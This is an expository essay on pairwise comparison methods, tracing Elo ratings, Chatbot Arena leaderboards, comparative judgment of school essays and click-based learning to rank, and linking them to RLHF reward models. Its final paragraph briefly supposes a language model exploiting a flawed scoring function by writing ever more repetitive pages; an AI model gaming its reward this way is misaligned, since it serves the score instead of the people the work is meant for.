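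Even for chess, a single pass through the results can waste information. *How I won the "Chess Ratings - Elo vs the Rest of the World" Competition* (2010) describes the program that won a contest that year to improve on Elo's predictions. The program went through the games about 50 times in small gradient steps and beat Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill.

Ratings also drift. When both players have the same K, the winner gains exactly as many points as the loser loses, so the total stays constant as long as nobody joins or leaves. But most people join as weak players, improve, and retire with more points than they started with. Those points come from other members, whose ratings fall even if they play just as well as before. Elo calculated that a player can lose 0.07 × K points per game against an opponent who is underrated by 50 points, or about two points at a K of 32. He suggested several remedies,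 including a higher K for juniors. The problem persists, and in March 2024 FIDE raised ratings below 2000 by 40% of their distance from 2000, so a player rated 1500 moved up to 1700.

When some styles of play do especially well against others, a player's apparent strength depends on which opponents they face, and no choice of K can fix this. In the earlier circle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. A's rating will settle around 147 points above B's if A plays only B, but around 147 points below C's if A plays only C.

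### Ranking language models by votes

In *Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) ranked language models with Elo ratings, which they borrowed directly from chess and credited to it. They launched a website where a visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site collected more than two million votes in its first year.

Online Elo was a poor fit for Chatbot Arena because the ratings depended on the order of the votes. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reports that replaying the same votes in reverse order changed the models' ratings substantially. The site's operators first shuffled the votes into 1,000 random orders and averaged the results. This made the ratings more stable, but the confidence intervals were too wide because they included the noise from the ordering.

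LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains why the operators switched to a Bradley–Terry fit in December 2023. They had every vote in one place, so they didn't need to update ratings one game at a time, as chess federations do. Most of the models also didn't change over time, so old votes were as informative as new ones. The switch barely changed the average ratings or the order of the models. It mainly improved the confidence intervals, which were now wider for new models with few votes.

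The assumption that models stay the same is less safe for models that companies run on their own servers, because a company can change them without notice. When LMSYS rated two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 separately, the March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version 1152. Users may have preferred the March version, but the mix of voters and questions may also have changed, and the March version was no longer on the site when some newer models were added.

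A narrow confidence interval doesn't rule out such problems. In an example from LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the code behind the site's leaderboard, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1124 with a 95% interval from about 1118 to 1131. That interval accounts for chance variation in the votes, but not for how well the voters represent other users or how a company chose which model to enter.

The last point became controversial in 2025, when *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study led by researchers at the AI company Cohere, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the arena before releasing Llama 4. Companies could choose to publish only their best result. If 27 equally good variants each had a standard error of 10 points, the highest-scoring one would on average be rated about 20 points too high. The study also found that a few large companies received far more of the arena's data than others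 and could use it to tune their models to the arena's voters. Cohere has models on the leaderboard too, and the arena's operators disputed several of the findings.

Another 2025 study, by Jenny Huang and colleagues, looked for the votes that most affected the rankings. In one arena dataset, removing two votes out of about 57,000 was enough to change which model came first. This shows that first place can be close to a tie, and that a handful of careless or dishonest votes could decide it. But the researchers chose the two votes with the largest effect they could find, so the result doesn't show that removing votes at random would change the leader.

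The arena still gives decent evidence about large gaps in what its visitors prefer. I would put little weight on a lead of a few points, especially when a company has had many attempts. Games companies had already faced a milder version of this problem. Herbrich and colleagues report that some Xbox players protected their ratings by picking their opponents, cheating or no longer playing.

### Rating players and scoring new items

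Elo scores attach to individual players, so an arena can use them to rate a language model but not an answer that the model has yet to write. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) represents each game as a list of numbers with one entry per player, all zero except for the two who are playing. Elo is then a logistic regression in which each player's only feature is their identity. It therefore has no information about a newcomer's strength before their first game, and the American chess federation treated newcomers' ratings as provisional until they had completed 25 games.

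A reward model can't wait that long, because the policy keeps writing answers that nobody has seen before. It therefore describes each answer by features that other answers share. In the simplest version, which Liu and colleagues set out, a language model turns the prompt x and answer y into a list of numbers φ(x, y), often several thousand of them, and the score is a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y)

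The update for a comparison between answers A and B is then

w ← w + η(y_A − p)(φ_A − φ_B)

where y_A is 1 if the person chose A and 0 otherwise, and p is the predicted chance of choosing A. The surprise y_A − p is the same as in Elo, but it changes weights that apply to every answer. Suppose the only two features are whether an answer is correct, with a weight of 2, and whether it is polite, with a weight of 1. A correct but rude answer scores 2 and a polite but wrong one scores 1, so the model gives the correct answer a 73% chance of winning even if nobody has compared either of them with anything.

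Christiano and colleagues (2017) compare differences in predicted reward to differences in Elo points, and for a pair of clips the comparison is exact. But it leaves out the step from storing a rating for each item to computing the rating from the item's features. Herbrich and colleagues had already suggested that step at the end of their TrueSkill paper, where they propose using feature vectors to rank items such as web pages, each represented by the words it contains.

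## Comparing versus grading in schools and psychology laboratories

A chess game can only show which player did better, but a person can also read an essay or a chatbot's answer on its own and give it a mark. Pairwise comparisons, unlike absolute ratings, leave out how much better the winner was. Supporters of comparison usually argue that people compare more reliably than they rate. Psychologists have studied this claim with tones and lines, and examiners have tested it on schoolwork.

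### Naming a tone and telling two apart

Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed experiments in which people identified a stimulus with nothing to compare it with. In one, listeners heard one tone at a time from a known set and gave the number assigned to it. With two or three tones they made no mistakes, with four they made a few, and with five or more they often got confused. Miller estimated that listeners could reliably sort tones into only about six classes, however many tones the experimenter used. The limits for loudness and saltiness were a little lower.

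People can discriminate between the same stimuli far better than they can name them. In 2005, Stewart, Brown and Chater, in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, proposed that listeners in these experiments judge the difference between the current tone and the previous one, and have no lasting mental scale to consult. If the experimenter has revealed that the last tone was number 4, and the new one seems two steps higher, the listener answers 6.

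Other psychologists dispute this. Scott Brown and two colleagues found that people became more accurate after a large jump between stimuli, and argued that the model could predict this improvement only by getting other effects wrong. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model does predict the improvement when researchers fit it to individual trials, though it underestimates the size. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* reports two experiments that count against the model. People did poorly when they had to say how far a stimulus was from the previous one, which is unexpected if they make that judgement whenever they identify a stimulus.

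The dispute is about how people make absolute judgments, and neither side denies that telling two stimuli apart is easier. It also concerns the size of a difference, whereas a pairwise comparison requires only a judgment of its direction.

Advocates of comparison in schools often cite the psychologist Donald Laming, who argued that all judgments are comparisons, even if only with something remembered. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, point out that advocates rarely quote his further claim that these judgments are "little better than ordinal". Laming thought people were better at comparing than at rating, but not good at either, and easily swayed by suggestion when they had no objective basis for a decision. He recommended that examinations use only questions that can be marked objectively.

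Essays also differ greatly from the tones used in laboratory experiments. Thurstone worked with handwriting samples and short statements, which a judge can take in almost at once. A judge comparing two essays has to remember the first while reading the second. Tom Bramley, a researcher at the exam organization Cambridge Assessment, suggested in 2007 that judges might then fall back on an internal standard, which comparison is supposed to make unnecessary. The laboratory results make the claim about essays plausible, but only experiments with essays can test it.

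### From pairs of essays to marks

Alastair Pollitt, then a research director at Cambridge Assessment, began exploring Thurstone's method for school assessment in the 1990s. Pollitt and later researchers named Thurstone as their source, so this borrowing is well documented. They fitted the Bradley–Terry model instead of Thurstone's own. The psychometrician David Andrich had shown in 1978 that the Bradley–Terry model is a type of Rasch model, a family that exam researchers already used.

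Examiners call this procedure comparative judgment, and *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026) gives a typical example.

1. They took 150 English essays from the GCSE, an exam that pupils in England usually take at 16, and recruited 15 experienced markers as judges.
2. Software drew pairs at random. Each judge saw 100 pairs, so each essay appeared in 20 comparisons.
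3. The judges picked the better essay in each pair, with no ties. Their instructions told them to decide holistically, said that gut reaction was fine, and asked for no reasons. A pair took 3.65 minutes on average.
4. A statistical model turned the 1,500 choices into a latent score for each essay.
5. The researchers checked for judges and essays that did not fit the model.

The last step uses misfit statistics, which measure how surprising a set of choices is. Let p be the model's probability that the first essay wins, and let y be 1 if the judge picked it and 0 if not. A statistic called outfit is the judge's average of

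(y − p)² / (p(1 − p))

If the model gives the first essay a 90% chance of being picked, a judge who picks it adds 0.11 to the sum, and a judge who picks the other one adds 9. A judge who disagrees with the model as often as it predicts will average about 1. A second statistic, infit, adds up the numerators and denominators separately before dividing, so one very unlikely choice affects it less. The same calculation over all the comparisons involving one essay shows whether the judges disagreed about it.

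Walland and Benton removed one judge whose statistics were worrying, which left an average of 18.67 comparisons per essay. They kept the misfitting essays because every pupil in a real exam needs a mark.

Exam researchers then usually report scale separation reliability, the share of the variation in scores that they can't put down to measurement error:

reliability = (variance of the scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the scores

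If scores have a standard deviation of 3 and a typical standard error of 0.67, the reliability is (9 − 0.45) / 9, or 0.95. A value of 1 would mean no measurement error. In 16 exercises between 1998 and 2015, reliability ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, and was usually higher than when examiners mark essays with a detailed mark scheme.

High reliability takes many comparisons. Across 49 exercises, researchers needed 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work to reach a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 to reach 0.90. Kinnear, Jones and Davies conclude in *Comparative judgement as a research tool* that ten are generally enough for research purposes, and recommend a threshold of 0.8 for scale separation reliability. No More Marking, a British company that runs the largest comparative judgment platform and has used it widely for primary school writing, asks schools for 20 comparisons per piece. Each comparison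 covers two pieces, so a school that submits 100 pieces of writing has to make 1,000 comparisons, as Hamilton and Tawn (2024) explain in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*.

### Adaptive pairing and the reliability it inflated

Much of that effort goes into easy decisions between good and bad essays, but the closest pairings are the most informative, as with Xbox matches. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the statistical information from a comparison is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one essay is preferred to the other. This is largest when either essay is equally likely to be preferred.

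Pollitt's adaptive comparative judgment, which he described in full in 2012, uses this to choose the pairs. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) traces the method to a project on digital portfolios in design and technology at Goldsmiths, University of London. In a first trial, six researchers compared 20 paper portfolios and repeatedly had to wait for one that someone else was reading. Their ranking correlated at 0.89 with an earlier one, but the method was clearly unworkable on paper for hundreds of pupils.

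The online version paired portfolios at random in the first round, then paired those with the same number of wins for the next three, as in a Swiss chess tournament. After that, the software estimated every portfolio's score at the end of each round and looked for pairs about 0.67 apart on the logistic scale. At that distance, the stronger portfolio should win two times out of three. Judges found this manageable, and a comparison still gives 90% of the maximum information. In the main trial, 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons of about 350 portfolios, less than 6% of the possible pairs. Pollitt reported a reliability of 0.95.

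This is active query selection with human judges, years before 2017. The method also uses comparisons and a model of choice, so it has three of the eight parts of the 2017 system. It lacks a scoring function that generalizes and a policy to train.

The high reliability was partly an artifact. In *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Bramley and Wheadon (2015) ran the adaptive procedure on simulated judgments and obtained reliabilities above 0.8 even when the judgments were random.

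Suppose, for example, that judges compare 100 essays by tossing a coin every time. After four rounds, about six essays will have won all their comparisons and about six will have lost them all. The software now pairs the early winners mostly with one another. They win about half of these comparisons, as the model predicts for equally strong essays, so their scores stay high. They are seldom compared with the early losers, so few results could show that the two groups are equal. The scores end up widely spread, and the reliability formula counts that spread as real differences in quality.

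Bramley and Vitello found the same problem with real judges and 150 GCSE essays. The adaptive exercise had a reported reliability of 0.97, while the one with random pairs had only 0.72. A complete set of comparisons among some of the essays suggested the adaptive figure should have been about 0.84. The adaptive scores were also slightly worse at predicting the pupils' other English results.

Digital Assess, the company that ran the Goldsmiths software, had a similar surprise with essays for the International Baccalaureate. Two teams of judges separately compared the same essays, each with a reliability of around 0.95, but their rankings correlated at only 0.64. In two studies of mathematics, the corresponding correlations were 0.86 and 0.87. Repeating the exercise with new judges is a much better test of reliability than a coefficient calculated from one team's choices, though it doubles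 the work.

The company's researchers recommended widening the gap between paired pieces of work to between 1.5 and 2.5 on the logistic scale, and ignoring the reliability figure for the first 12 to 15 rounds. Bramley told Kimbell that a gap of 1.5 and at least 15 rounds seemed sensible, but asked whether adaptive pairing was worthwhile when random pairing is only somewhat slower. No More Marking stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme because of concerns about inflated reliability.

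Hamilton and Tawn think this caution is holding the method back. They simulated 1,000 assessments of 100 items with 20 comparisons each, for several distributions of quality. With random pairing, four standard corrections all reduced the bias in the estimated scores. With Swiss-tournament pairing, only one worked well, and it wasn't the one No More Marking uses. A further correction based on repeated simulation removed most of the remaining bias. Adaptive pairing may therefore be worthwhile, as long as the scoring accounts for how the software chose the pairs.

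### Is it the comparing or the number of judgments?

In comparative judgment, judges compare essays in pairs. Each essay also gets a dozen or more judgments, instead of the one it gets in ordinary marking, and a statistical model combines them. A fair test has to separate these advantages from any benefit of placing two essays side by side.

In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (2018), Benton and Gallacher turned marks into artificial comparisons, using the 150 essays from Bramley and Vitello's study. In a separate project, 17 examiners had each marked all the essays out of 40. Benton and Gallacher took the random pairs that the comparative judges had seen and replaced each judge with one of these examiners. The essay that the examiner had marked higher counted as the winner, with ties settled at random. They then fitted the same kind of model to these comparisons.

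The resulting scores predicted pupils' results in other English assessments about as well as scores from real comparisons did. With the same number of judgments and type of analysis, comparing essays directly had no visible advantage over marking them one at a time.

A single examiner's mark did worse partly because examiners use the scale differently. Suppose a strict examiner gives essay A 20 marks and a lenient one gives the weaker essay B 24. B ranks higher, although both examiners would have preferred A if they had read the two together. A comparison avoids this problem because one person applies the same standard to both essays. Subtracting each examiner's average mark and dividing by the standard deviation of that examiner's marks also avoids it. This adjustment removed all of the adaptive exercise's advantage over single marking and almost half of the random exercise's.

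By a rough estimate based on examiners' recollections, a comparison took 3.5 minutes and a traditional mark about 7. Since each comparison covers two essays, comparing produced judgments about four times as fast. But each essay needed so many judgments that the whole exercise took as long as marking every essay three times, and its scores predicted other results only as well as scores from marking every essay twice.

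Much shorter judging times would change this calculation. A No More Marking blog post reported that judges compared GCSE essays in as little as 23 seconds. Benton and Gallacher calculated that judges would have had to read almost 3,000 words a minute if the essays were as long as those in their own study. The essays may have been shorter, or judges may have remembered ones they had already seen.

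The study used only one exam question, and fewer than 130 pupils had the other results needed for the correlations, so small differences between methods could easily be due to chance. The artificial comparisons relied on conscientious markers with a detailed mark scheme, and might have done worse with ratings from people without such guidance.

Walland and Benton followed it up by simplifying the absolute rating. In their "levels-only" method, a marker gives an essay a level from 0 to 6 for content and organization and from 0 to 4 for technical accuracy, without deciding where within that level it falls. They checked the scores against the same pupils' marks on a similar essay in another exam.

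| Method | Judgments per essay | Hours for 1,000 essays | Reliability | Correlation with the other essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional marking | 1 | 149 | 0.50–0.73 (from other studies) | 0.60–0.64 |
| Levels-only | 2 | 104 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Levels-only | 3 | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Pairwise comparison | 4 | 122 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Pairwise comparison | 10 | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Pairwise comparison | 18.67 | 568 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

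Three quick ratings predicted the other essay as well as ten comparisons did, in about half the time. The correlations are safer to compare than the reliabilities, because the researchers had to calculate reliability differently for each method. The differences in correlation between levels-only marking and comparison were not statistically significant, and each method had its own set of essays. The result is still some evidence against the view that comparison is inherently better, because the quicker method uses absolute ratings.

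In the same study, judges ranked essays in packs of ten. Each pack took about half an hour, and the correlation never rose above 0.64. Those essays also had the lowest correlation under traditional marking, so the ranking method may not have caused the low result.

### What agreement leaves out

Pollitt argued that if many experts agree that one piece of work is more creative than another, there could hardly be better evidence that it is. Kelly and colleagues call this the "intrinsic validity" argument and object that its advocates seldom say who counts as an expert. Different studies have used subject specialists, teachers or pupils as judges. Pollitt suggested that parents, politicians and journalists could also take part, and that their judgments could be left out if they turned out to be misfits.

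If comparative judgment is valuable because it combines the views of different experts, removing an expert for having a different view seems to defeat the purpose. Removing a careless judge is easier to justify, but a high misfit statistic doesn't show whether a judge was careless or disagreed on principle, and removing the judge will make the scale more consistent in either case.

Consistency also doesn't show that judges are looking for the right thing. In a study of reports on a chemistry experiment, teachers and students each produced a reliable scale (0.874 and 0.893), but the teachers favored scientific explanation while the students favored factual recall. In an earlier study with videos of an English speaking test, the candidates' personalities and physical attractiveness partly influenced the judges. More comparisons would make the scale more precise but would not reduce such a bias.

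Kelly and colleagues cited Ian Jones and Matthew Inglis as believers in intrinsic validity, but the two deny ever having held the view. In *The validity of comparative judgement* (2023), they agree that it would be a weak basis for reforming exams and say this is why they have spent years checking scores against other evidence. When secondary school pupils answered open-ended mathematics questions, their numeracy test results predicted their comparative judgment scores, but their writing skills did not. For primary school pupils, both predicted the scores, so judges may have been rewarding good writing as well as good mathematics.

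They also found that expertise matters in at least some subjects. When people who had not studied mathematics since age 16 compared mathematical work, their judgments were unreliable and agreed only modestly with those of research mathematicians. Pupils judging one another's work fell in between. Kelly and colleagues list several studies of other tasks in which untrained judges did about as well as trained ones or agreed closely with experts. These results suggest that people can compare work without instructions if they already understand what makes it good.

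Benton and Gallacher's results are also somewhat reassuring. Scores from comparing random pairs of essays correlated at 0.80 with the average of all 17 examiners' marks. The comparative scores were so noisy that even perfect agreement on what makes an essay good would have produced a correlation of only about 0.85. The comparative judges also favored long essays no more than the chief examiner did. But they were experienced markers of the same exam and may have been applying the mark scheme from memory.

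Kelly and colleagues' complaint about transparency is harder to answer with correlations. A pupil who appeals against a mark can ask which criteria the work failed to meet. A pupil told only that the work lost 12 of 20 comparisons learns very little about why, and the extra comparisons Pollitt proposed for appeals wouldn't explain any more.

### When each format is better

Comparisons make most sense when judges don't share a scale and nobody can easily give them one. This happens when the quality being judged is hard to define, or when each person judges too few items for anyone to estimate how strict they are. Judges also need little training to compare items. Comparisons work best on short items, because the judge has to read two for each answer.

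Ratings work better than comparisons when a small group of raters can each judge many items and somebody adjusts for their habits. Ratings on a ten-point scale can also show that one essay is much better than another, which takes many comparisons to establish. Judging whether work is good enough requires an absolute standard, because the best essay in a weak class will win all its comparisons even if it deserves to fail.

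Most of the conditions that favor comparisons apply to people judging a language model's answers. Helpfulness is hard to define, and developers may employ many judges with different standards. Comparing two answers to the same prompt also cancels out the prompt's difficulty and the judge's severity. On the other hand, a long answer takes as much reading as an essay, and a developer whose raters each judge thousands of answers has plenty of data to adjust their ratings for severity.

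The school experiments can't show which format is better for training a reward model. A school needs an accurate score for each essay, so it collects ten or twenty judgments of each one. A reward model pools evidence across answers, so it can learn from answers that people judged only once. It therefore benefits from many judgments whether they are comparisons or ratings. Benton and Gallacher's result is thus a reason to test the two formats against each other, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, rather than assume that comparisons will work better.

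Comparisons used to train models also lack an absolute standard. If both answers to a medical question are dangerous, a person who has to choose will still pick one, and training will raise its score relative to the other. A developer who wants the model to learn that neither is acceptable has to ask the person separately whether each answer is acceptable.

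## Search engines that learn to rank from clicks

A school can collect twenty judgments of each essay, but a search engine has to order thousands of web pages for a query it may never have received before, and nobody has judged most of those pages. The search engine needs a function that computes a score from features of the query and the page, so that sorting by score puts the most useful pages first. Fitting such a function to examples of good orderings is called learning to rank.

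Thurstone's, Bradley and Terry's and Elo's methods could only score items that somebody had already compared. A search engine can instead compute a page's score from features. Typical features are the number of words that the query and the page share and the length of the page's address. As in the simplest reward models, the score can be a weighted sum of the features, w · φ(q, d) for a query q and a document d. Only the order within one query matters, so training never compares pages retrieved for different queries.

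A computer could also learn to compare two pages directly. In *Learning to Order Things*, Cohen, Schapire and Singer first learn a function that predicts whether one item should come before another, then look for the ordering that agrees with it best. But 1,000 pages form 499,500 pairs, and the predictions may be circular, placing A before B, B before C, and C before A. Most later researchers trained on pairs but gave each page its own score, as developers now do with reward models.

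### Learning scores from ordered pairs

Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer (1999), in *Large Margin Rank Boundaries for Ordinal Regression*, presented a method for predicting grades that have an order but no fixed spacing, such as "relevant" and "partly relevant". (Herbrich and Graepel later worked on TrueSkill.) The method scores every item and divides the range of scores into one interval per grade. It is trained on pairs of items with different grades to score the better item higher by a clear margin. Statisticians had usually handled such grades with a probability model of a latent variable. Herbrich and colleagues deliberately avoided assuming one, so their method learns a scoring function that generalizes to new items but doesn't model how people choose between them.

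The computer scientist Thorsten Joachims dropped the intervals, because a search engine needs only the order. His ranking SVM, which Joachims, in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), introduced, adapts the support vector machine, a method that separates two classes of examples by the widest possible gap. For each pair in which document i should rank above document j, it asks that

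w · φ_i ≥ w · φ_j + 1 − ξ

where ξ is the amount by which the pair falls short of a one-point lead. The algorithm keeps both the weights and the total shortfall small. Finding the weights that put the most pairs in the right order would be a more direct goal, but no known method does that efficiently in general. Moving both documents to one side turns the condition into w · (φ_i − φ_j) ≥ 1 − ξ, so the algorithm learns from differences between features, like the feature-based version of Elo's update.

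*An Efficient Boosting Algorithm for Combining Preferences* (Freund, Iyer and colleagues, 1998) describes RankBoost, which builds a score from many crude rules. One rule might favor any page in a particular search engine's top ten. The algorithm picks a rule, gives more weight to the pairs that the rule ordered wrongly, then picks another rule that does well on those pairs. The final score is a weighted sum of the rules. Freund and colleagues wanted to combine the results of several search engines, or to rank films for one viewer using other viewers' rankings.

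### RankNet and the reward model's loss

Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, added a probability model and a neural network. They worked at Microsoft and called their system RankNet. It computes scores s_i and s_j for two documents and sets the probability that i should rank above j to σ(s_i − s_j). If the target probability is P, the loss is

−P(s_i − s_j) + log(1 + exp(s_i − s_j))

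When document i should definitely come first, P is 1 and the loss simplifies to

log(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

A reward model's loss on one comparison is −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). Since σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d), this equals

log(1 + exp(−(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))))

The two formulas are the same, with the query replaced by the prompt x, the better document's score s_i by r(x, chosen), and the worse document's score s_j by r(x, rejected). RankNet also sets P to one half for two documents of equal rank, and Christiano and colleagues did the same when a person judged two clips equally good.

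The ranking SVM, RankBoost and RankNet all penalize a pair according to the gap d between the better document's score and the worse one's:

| Gap d | Ranking SVM: max(0, 1 − d) | RankBoost: e^−d | RankNet: log(1 + e^−d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 2 | 2.72 | 1.31 |
| −3 | 4 | 20.09 | 3.05 |

A single mislabeled pair can dominate RankBoost's total penalty, while RankNet's penalty grows roughly linearly with the size of the scoring error. Burges and colleagues expected this slower growth to help with noisy labels. Of the three penalties, only RankNet's is the negative logarithm of a Bradley–Terry probability.

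However, they did not present RankNet as an application of Bradley and Terry's work. They credited the logistic function to a 1988 paper on neural networks, and cited Bradley and Terry's model only to explain why they found it too restrictive. They objected that no set of Bradley–Terry strengths can make A certain to beat B and B certain to beat C. This is true, but no finite RankNet scores can do it either, because the logistic function never reaches 1.

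Microsoft's retrospective *RankNet* describes how the network was trained. The network processes the two documents in a pair, and stochastic gradient descent adjusts its parameters slightly to move their scores in the right direction.

The main test of RankNet used 17,004 queries from a commercial search engine, each with up to 1,000 pages retrieved by a simpler ranker. People had rated some of the pages from 1 (poor match) to 5 (excellent match). The researchers described each page by 569 features and trained on 3,464,289 pairs made from about 384,000 pages. The comparisons therefore came from absolute ratings, as in Benton and Gallacher's later experiment with examiners' marks.

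Burges and colleagues measured success with NDCG, a score calculated over the top 15 results. A page with rating r gets 2^r − 1 points, so a 5 gets 31 and a 3 gets 7. Pages get fewer points the lower they are ranked, and a page in 15th place gets a quarter of what it would get in first. NDCG is the total divided by the highest possible total, so a perfect ordering scores 1.

| Method | NDCG on test queries |
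|---|---|
| RankNet, two layers | 0.488 |
| RankNet, one layer | 0.477 |
| RankProp, an earlier neural network | 0.460 |
| Best version of PRank, which learns from one page at a time | 0.454 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.01, so the second layer's advantage could be due to chance. The scores look low partly because only about 1% of the test pages had ratings, and a good page without a rating added nothing to the score. The larger network had ten hidden units and about 5,700 parameters, and it still depended on hand-designed features.

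RankNet thus trained a neural network with the reward model's loss 12 years before the 2017 experiment, but it is hard to show that the later team took anything from it. Christiano and colleagues cited Bradley and Terry for the formula and did not discuss search ranking in their related work. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues wrote in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that their reward modeling approach "was developed in prior work on learning to rank", and cited Joachims. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote both the 2017 and 2020 papers, but the team may have recognized the similarity only after 2017. The ranking SVM's influence on the 2017 work is easier to trace, through robot-learning researchers who used it to learn from preferences.

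### Clicks as comparisons

Expert ratings are expensive, and people seldom volunteer feedback on search results, but search engines record clicks, a form of implicit feedback. Joachims gave evidence against counting each click as a vote for the page, using data from an earlier search engine at Carnegie Mellon University. People judged its three ranking methods to differ substantially in quality, yet the average position of the clicked results was almost the same for all three, between 6.0 and 6.3. People seemed to click on whichever of the results they saw looked most promising, even when all of those were poor.

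Joachims therefore read a click as a comparison. Suppose someone clicks on results 1, 3 and 7. If they read from the top, they saw result 2 and skipped it before clicking on 3, so they probably prefer 3 to 2. By the same reasoning, they probably prefer 7 to 2, 4, 5 and 6. The click on result 1 yields no comparison, because there was nothing above it to skip. Results below 7 yield none either, because the person may not have seen them.

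Every comparison extracted this way favors a result that the engine had placed lower, so a learner could satisfy all of them by reversing the list. Joachims added artificial comparisons that placed each clicked page above 50 pages chosen at random, which helped keep the new ranking somewhat close to the original. The KL penalty in RLHF has a similar effect, although this is only a resemblance.

The argument depends on whether people look at the results they skip. For *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues recorded the eye movements of students using Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. The first phase produced usable recordings from 29 students. Before clicking on the third result, the students had looked at the second in 83% of cases and at the first in 74%. They looked at the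 result just below the clicked one only about half the time.

A second phase produced usable recordings from 16 students. Some saw Google's top two results swapped, and others saw the whole page of results in reverse order. None suspected that the order had been changed. Separate judges, who saw the results in random order, decided which were more relevant.

The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked far more on the first. When they clicked on only one of the two in Google's normal order, they chose the first 19 times out of 20 if it was more relevant, but chose the second only 2 times out of 7 if that one was more relevant. After the swap, they chose a more relevant second result 7 times out of 17. The researchers attributed this position bias to trust in Google's ranking. The samples are small, but the swap makes it unlikely that relevance alone explains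 the extra clicks on the top results. Clicks also depended on the quality of the whole list, as students clicked on less relevant pages when the results were reversed.

In the first phase, treating a clicked result as preferred over the skipped ones above it matched a judge's preference 80.8% of the time, while two human judges agreed 89.5% of the time. Accuracy did not change significantly when the researchers swapped or reversed the results, because a person who skips the top result to click a lower one is acting against the bias toward higher-ranked results.

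Another rule, that people prefer a clicked result to the unclicked one just below it, looked even better, at 84.1% accuracy. But this rule can only produce preferences that agree with Google's order, and someone who always clicked the first result would have scored 62.4%. When the results were reversed, the rule's accuracy fell to 70%.

These figures concern the titles and short extracts that people see before clicking. When judges assessed the pages themselves, accuracy in the second phase was 78.2%, compared with 86.4% agreement between judges. Clicks are therefore noisier than deliberate judgments, but a search engine can collect far more of them. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations in Web Search* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007) later extended this work and found that, when someone reworded a search, comparisons inferred from clicks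 were also accurate between results from the different queries.

### Comparing whole rankings

Clicks can also show which of two ranking methods is better. Interleaving merges their results into a single list so that a person who stops reading at any point has seen almost equal numbers of each method's top results. Neither method then benefits much from position bias. In Joachims's example, someone clicks on three of method A's top four results and one of method B's, which counts as a win for A. Visitors to Chatbot Arena similarly compare two anonymous systems, but they know they are voting.

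Joachims used interleaving to test the ranking SVM on about 20 computer scientists at the University of Dortmund. The algorithm first learned from the clicks on 260 of their queries. In the test, people then clicked more on its results for 29 queries and more on Google's for 13. If there were no preference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time.

The result is good evidence that clicks from a few hundred queries can adapt a ranking to a small group of users. The program learned, for example, to favor a website of scientific papers, which suited its users. The result doesn't show that 260 queries were enough to build a better search engine than Google, because the program re-ranked pages from five existing engines, and one of its most heavily weighted features was whether a page appeared in Google's top ten.

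Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, turned such tests into a way to keep improving a ranker while people use it. In an ordinary bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses an option and sees its reward. In a dueling bandit problem, the player chooses two options and sees only which one wins. A ranker with weights w beats one with weights w′ with probability σ(v(w) − v(w′)), where v is a ranker's unobserved value. Yue and Joachims allow several curves for σ, and with the logistic curve this is the Bradley–Terry model. Yue, Broder and colleagues studied the version with a fixed number of options in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*.

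Their algorithm for improving a ranker works as follows.

1. Start with a ranker that has weights w.
2. Make a second ranker by changing the weights slightly in a random direction.
3. Compare the two on a user's query by interleaving.
4. If the second ranker wins, move w a little in its direction. Otherwise keep w, and try another direction on the next query.

The algorithm has to avoid showing people bad results while it learns. Yue and Joachims measured how far it falls short by regret. If 60% of people would prefer the best possible ranker to the first one shown, and 55% would prefer it to the second, that comparison adds the excess over 50%, 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, to total regret. Under their assumptions, average regret per comparison shrinks towards zero, but halving its guaranteed upper limit takes 16 times as many comparisons.

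They tested the algorithm on search data that Burges supplied, using a program to simulate the user. After ten million comparisons, the best version reached an NDCG of 0.596 over the top ten results. A ranking SVM reached 0.612, but it learned from preferences between individual documents, while the bandit algorithm was told only which ranking won each comparison.

Like the 2017 method, this algorithm gathers feedback during learning. But it never fits a model of v, so it needs a new comparison for every step it tries. A busy search engine could collect that many comparisons. The contractors in the 2017 experiment compared at most a few thousand pairs of clips per task, and the reward model supplied the rest of the training signal.

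### Ordering pages and writing answers

A ranker orders an existing set of documents for a query and can't add to the set. If its scoring function overvalues pages that repeat the words of the query, the search engine will put a repetitive page near the top, but only if one exists. A language model trained to score well on the same function would learn to write such pages and to make them more repetitive than any in its training data.

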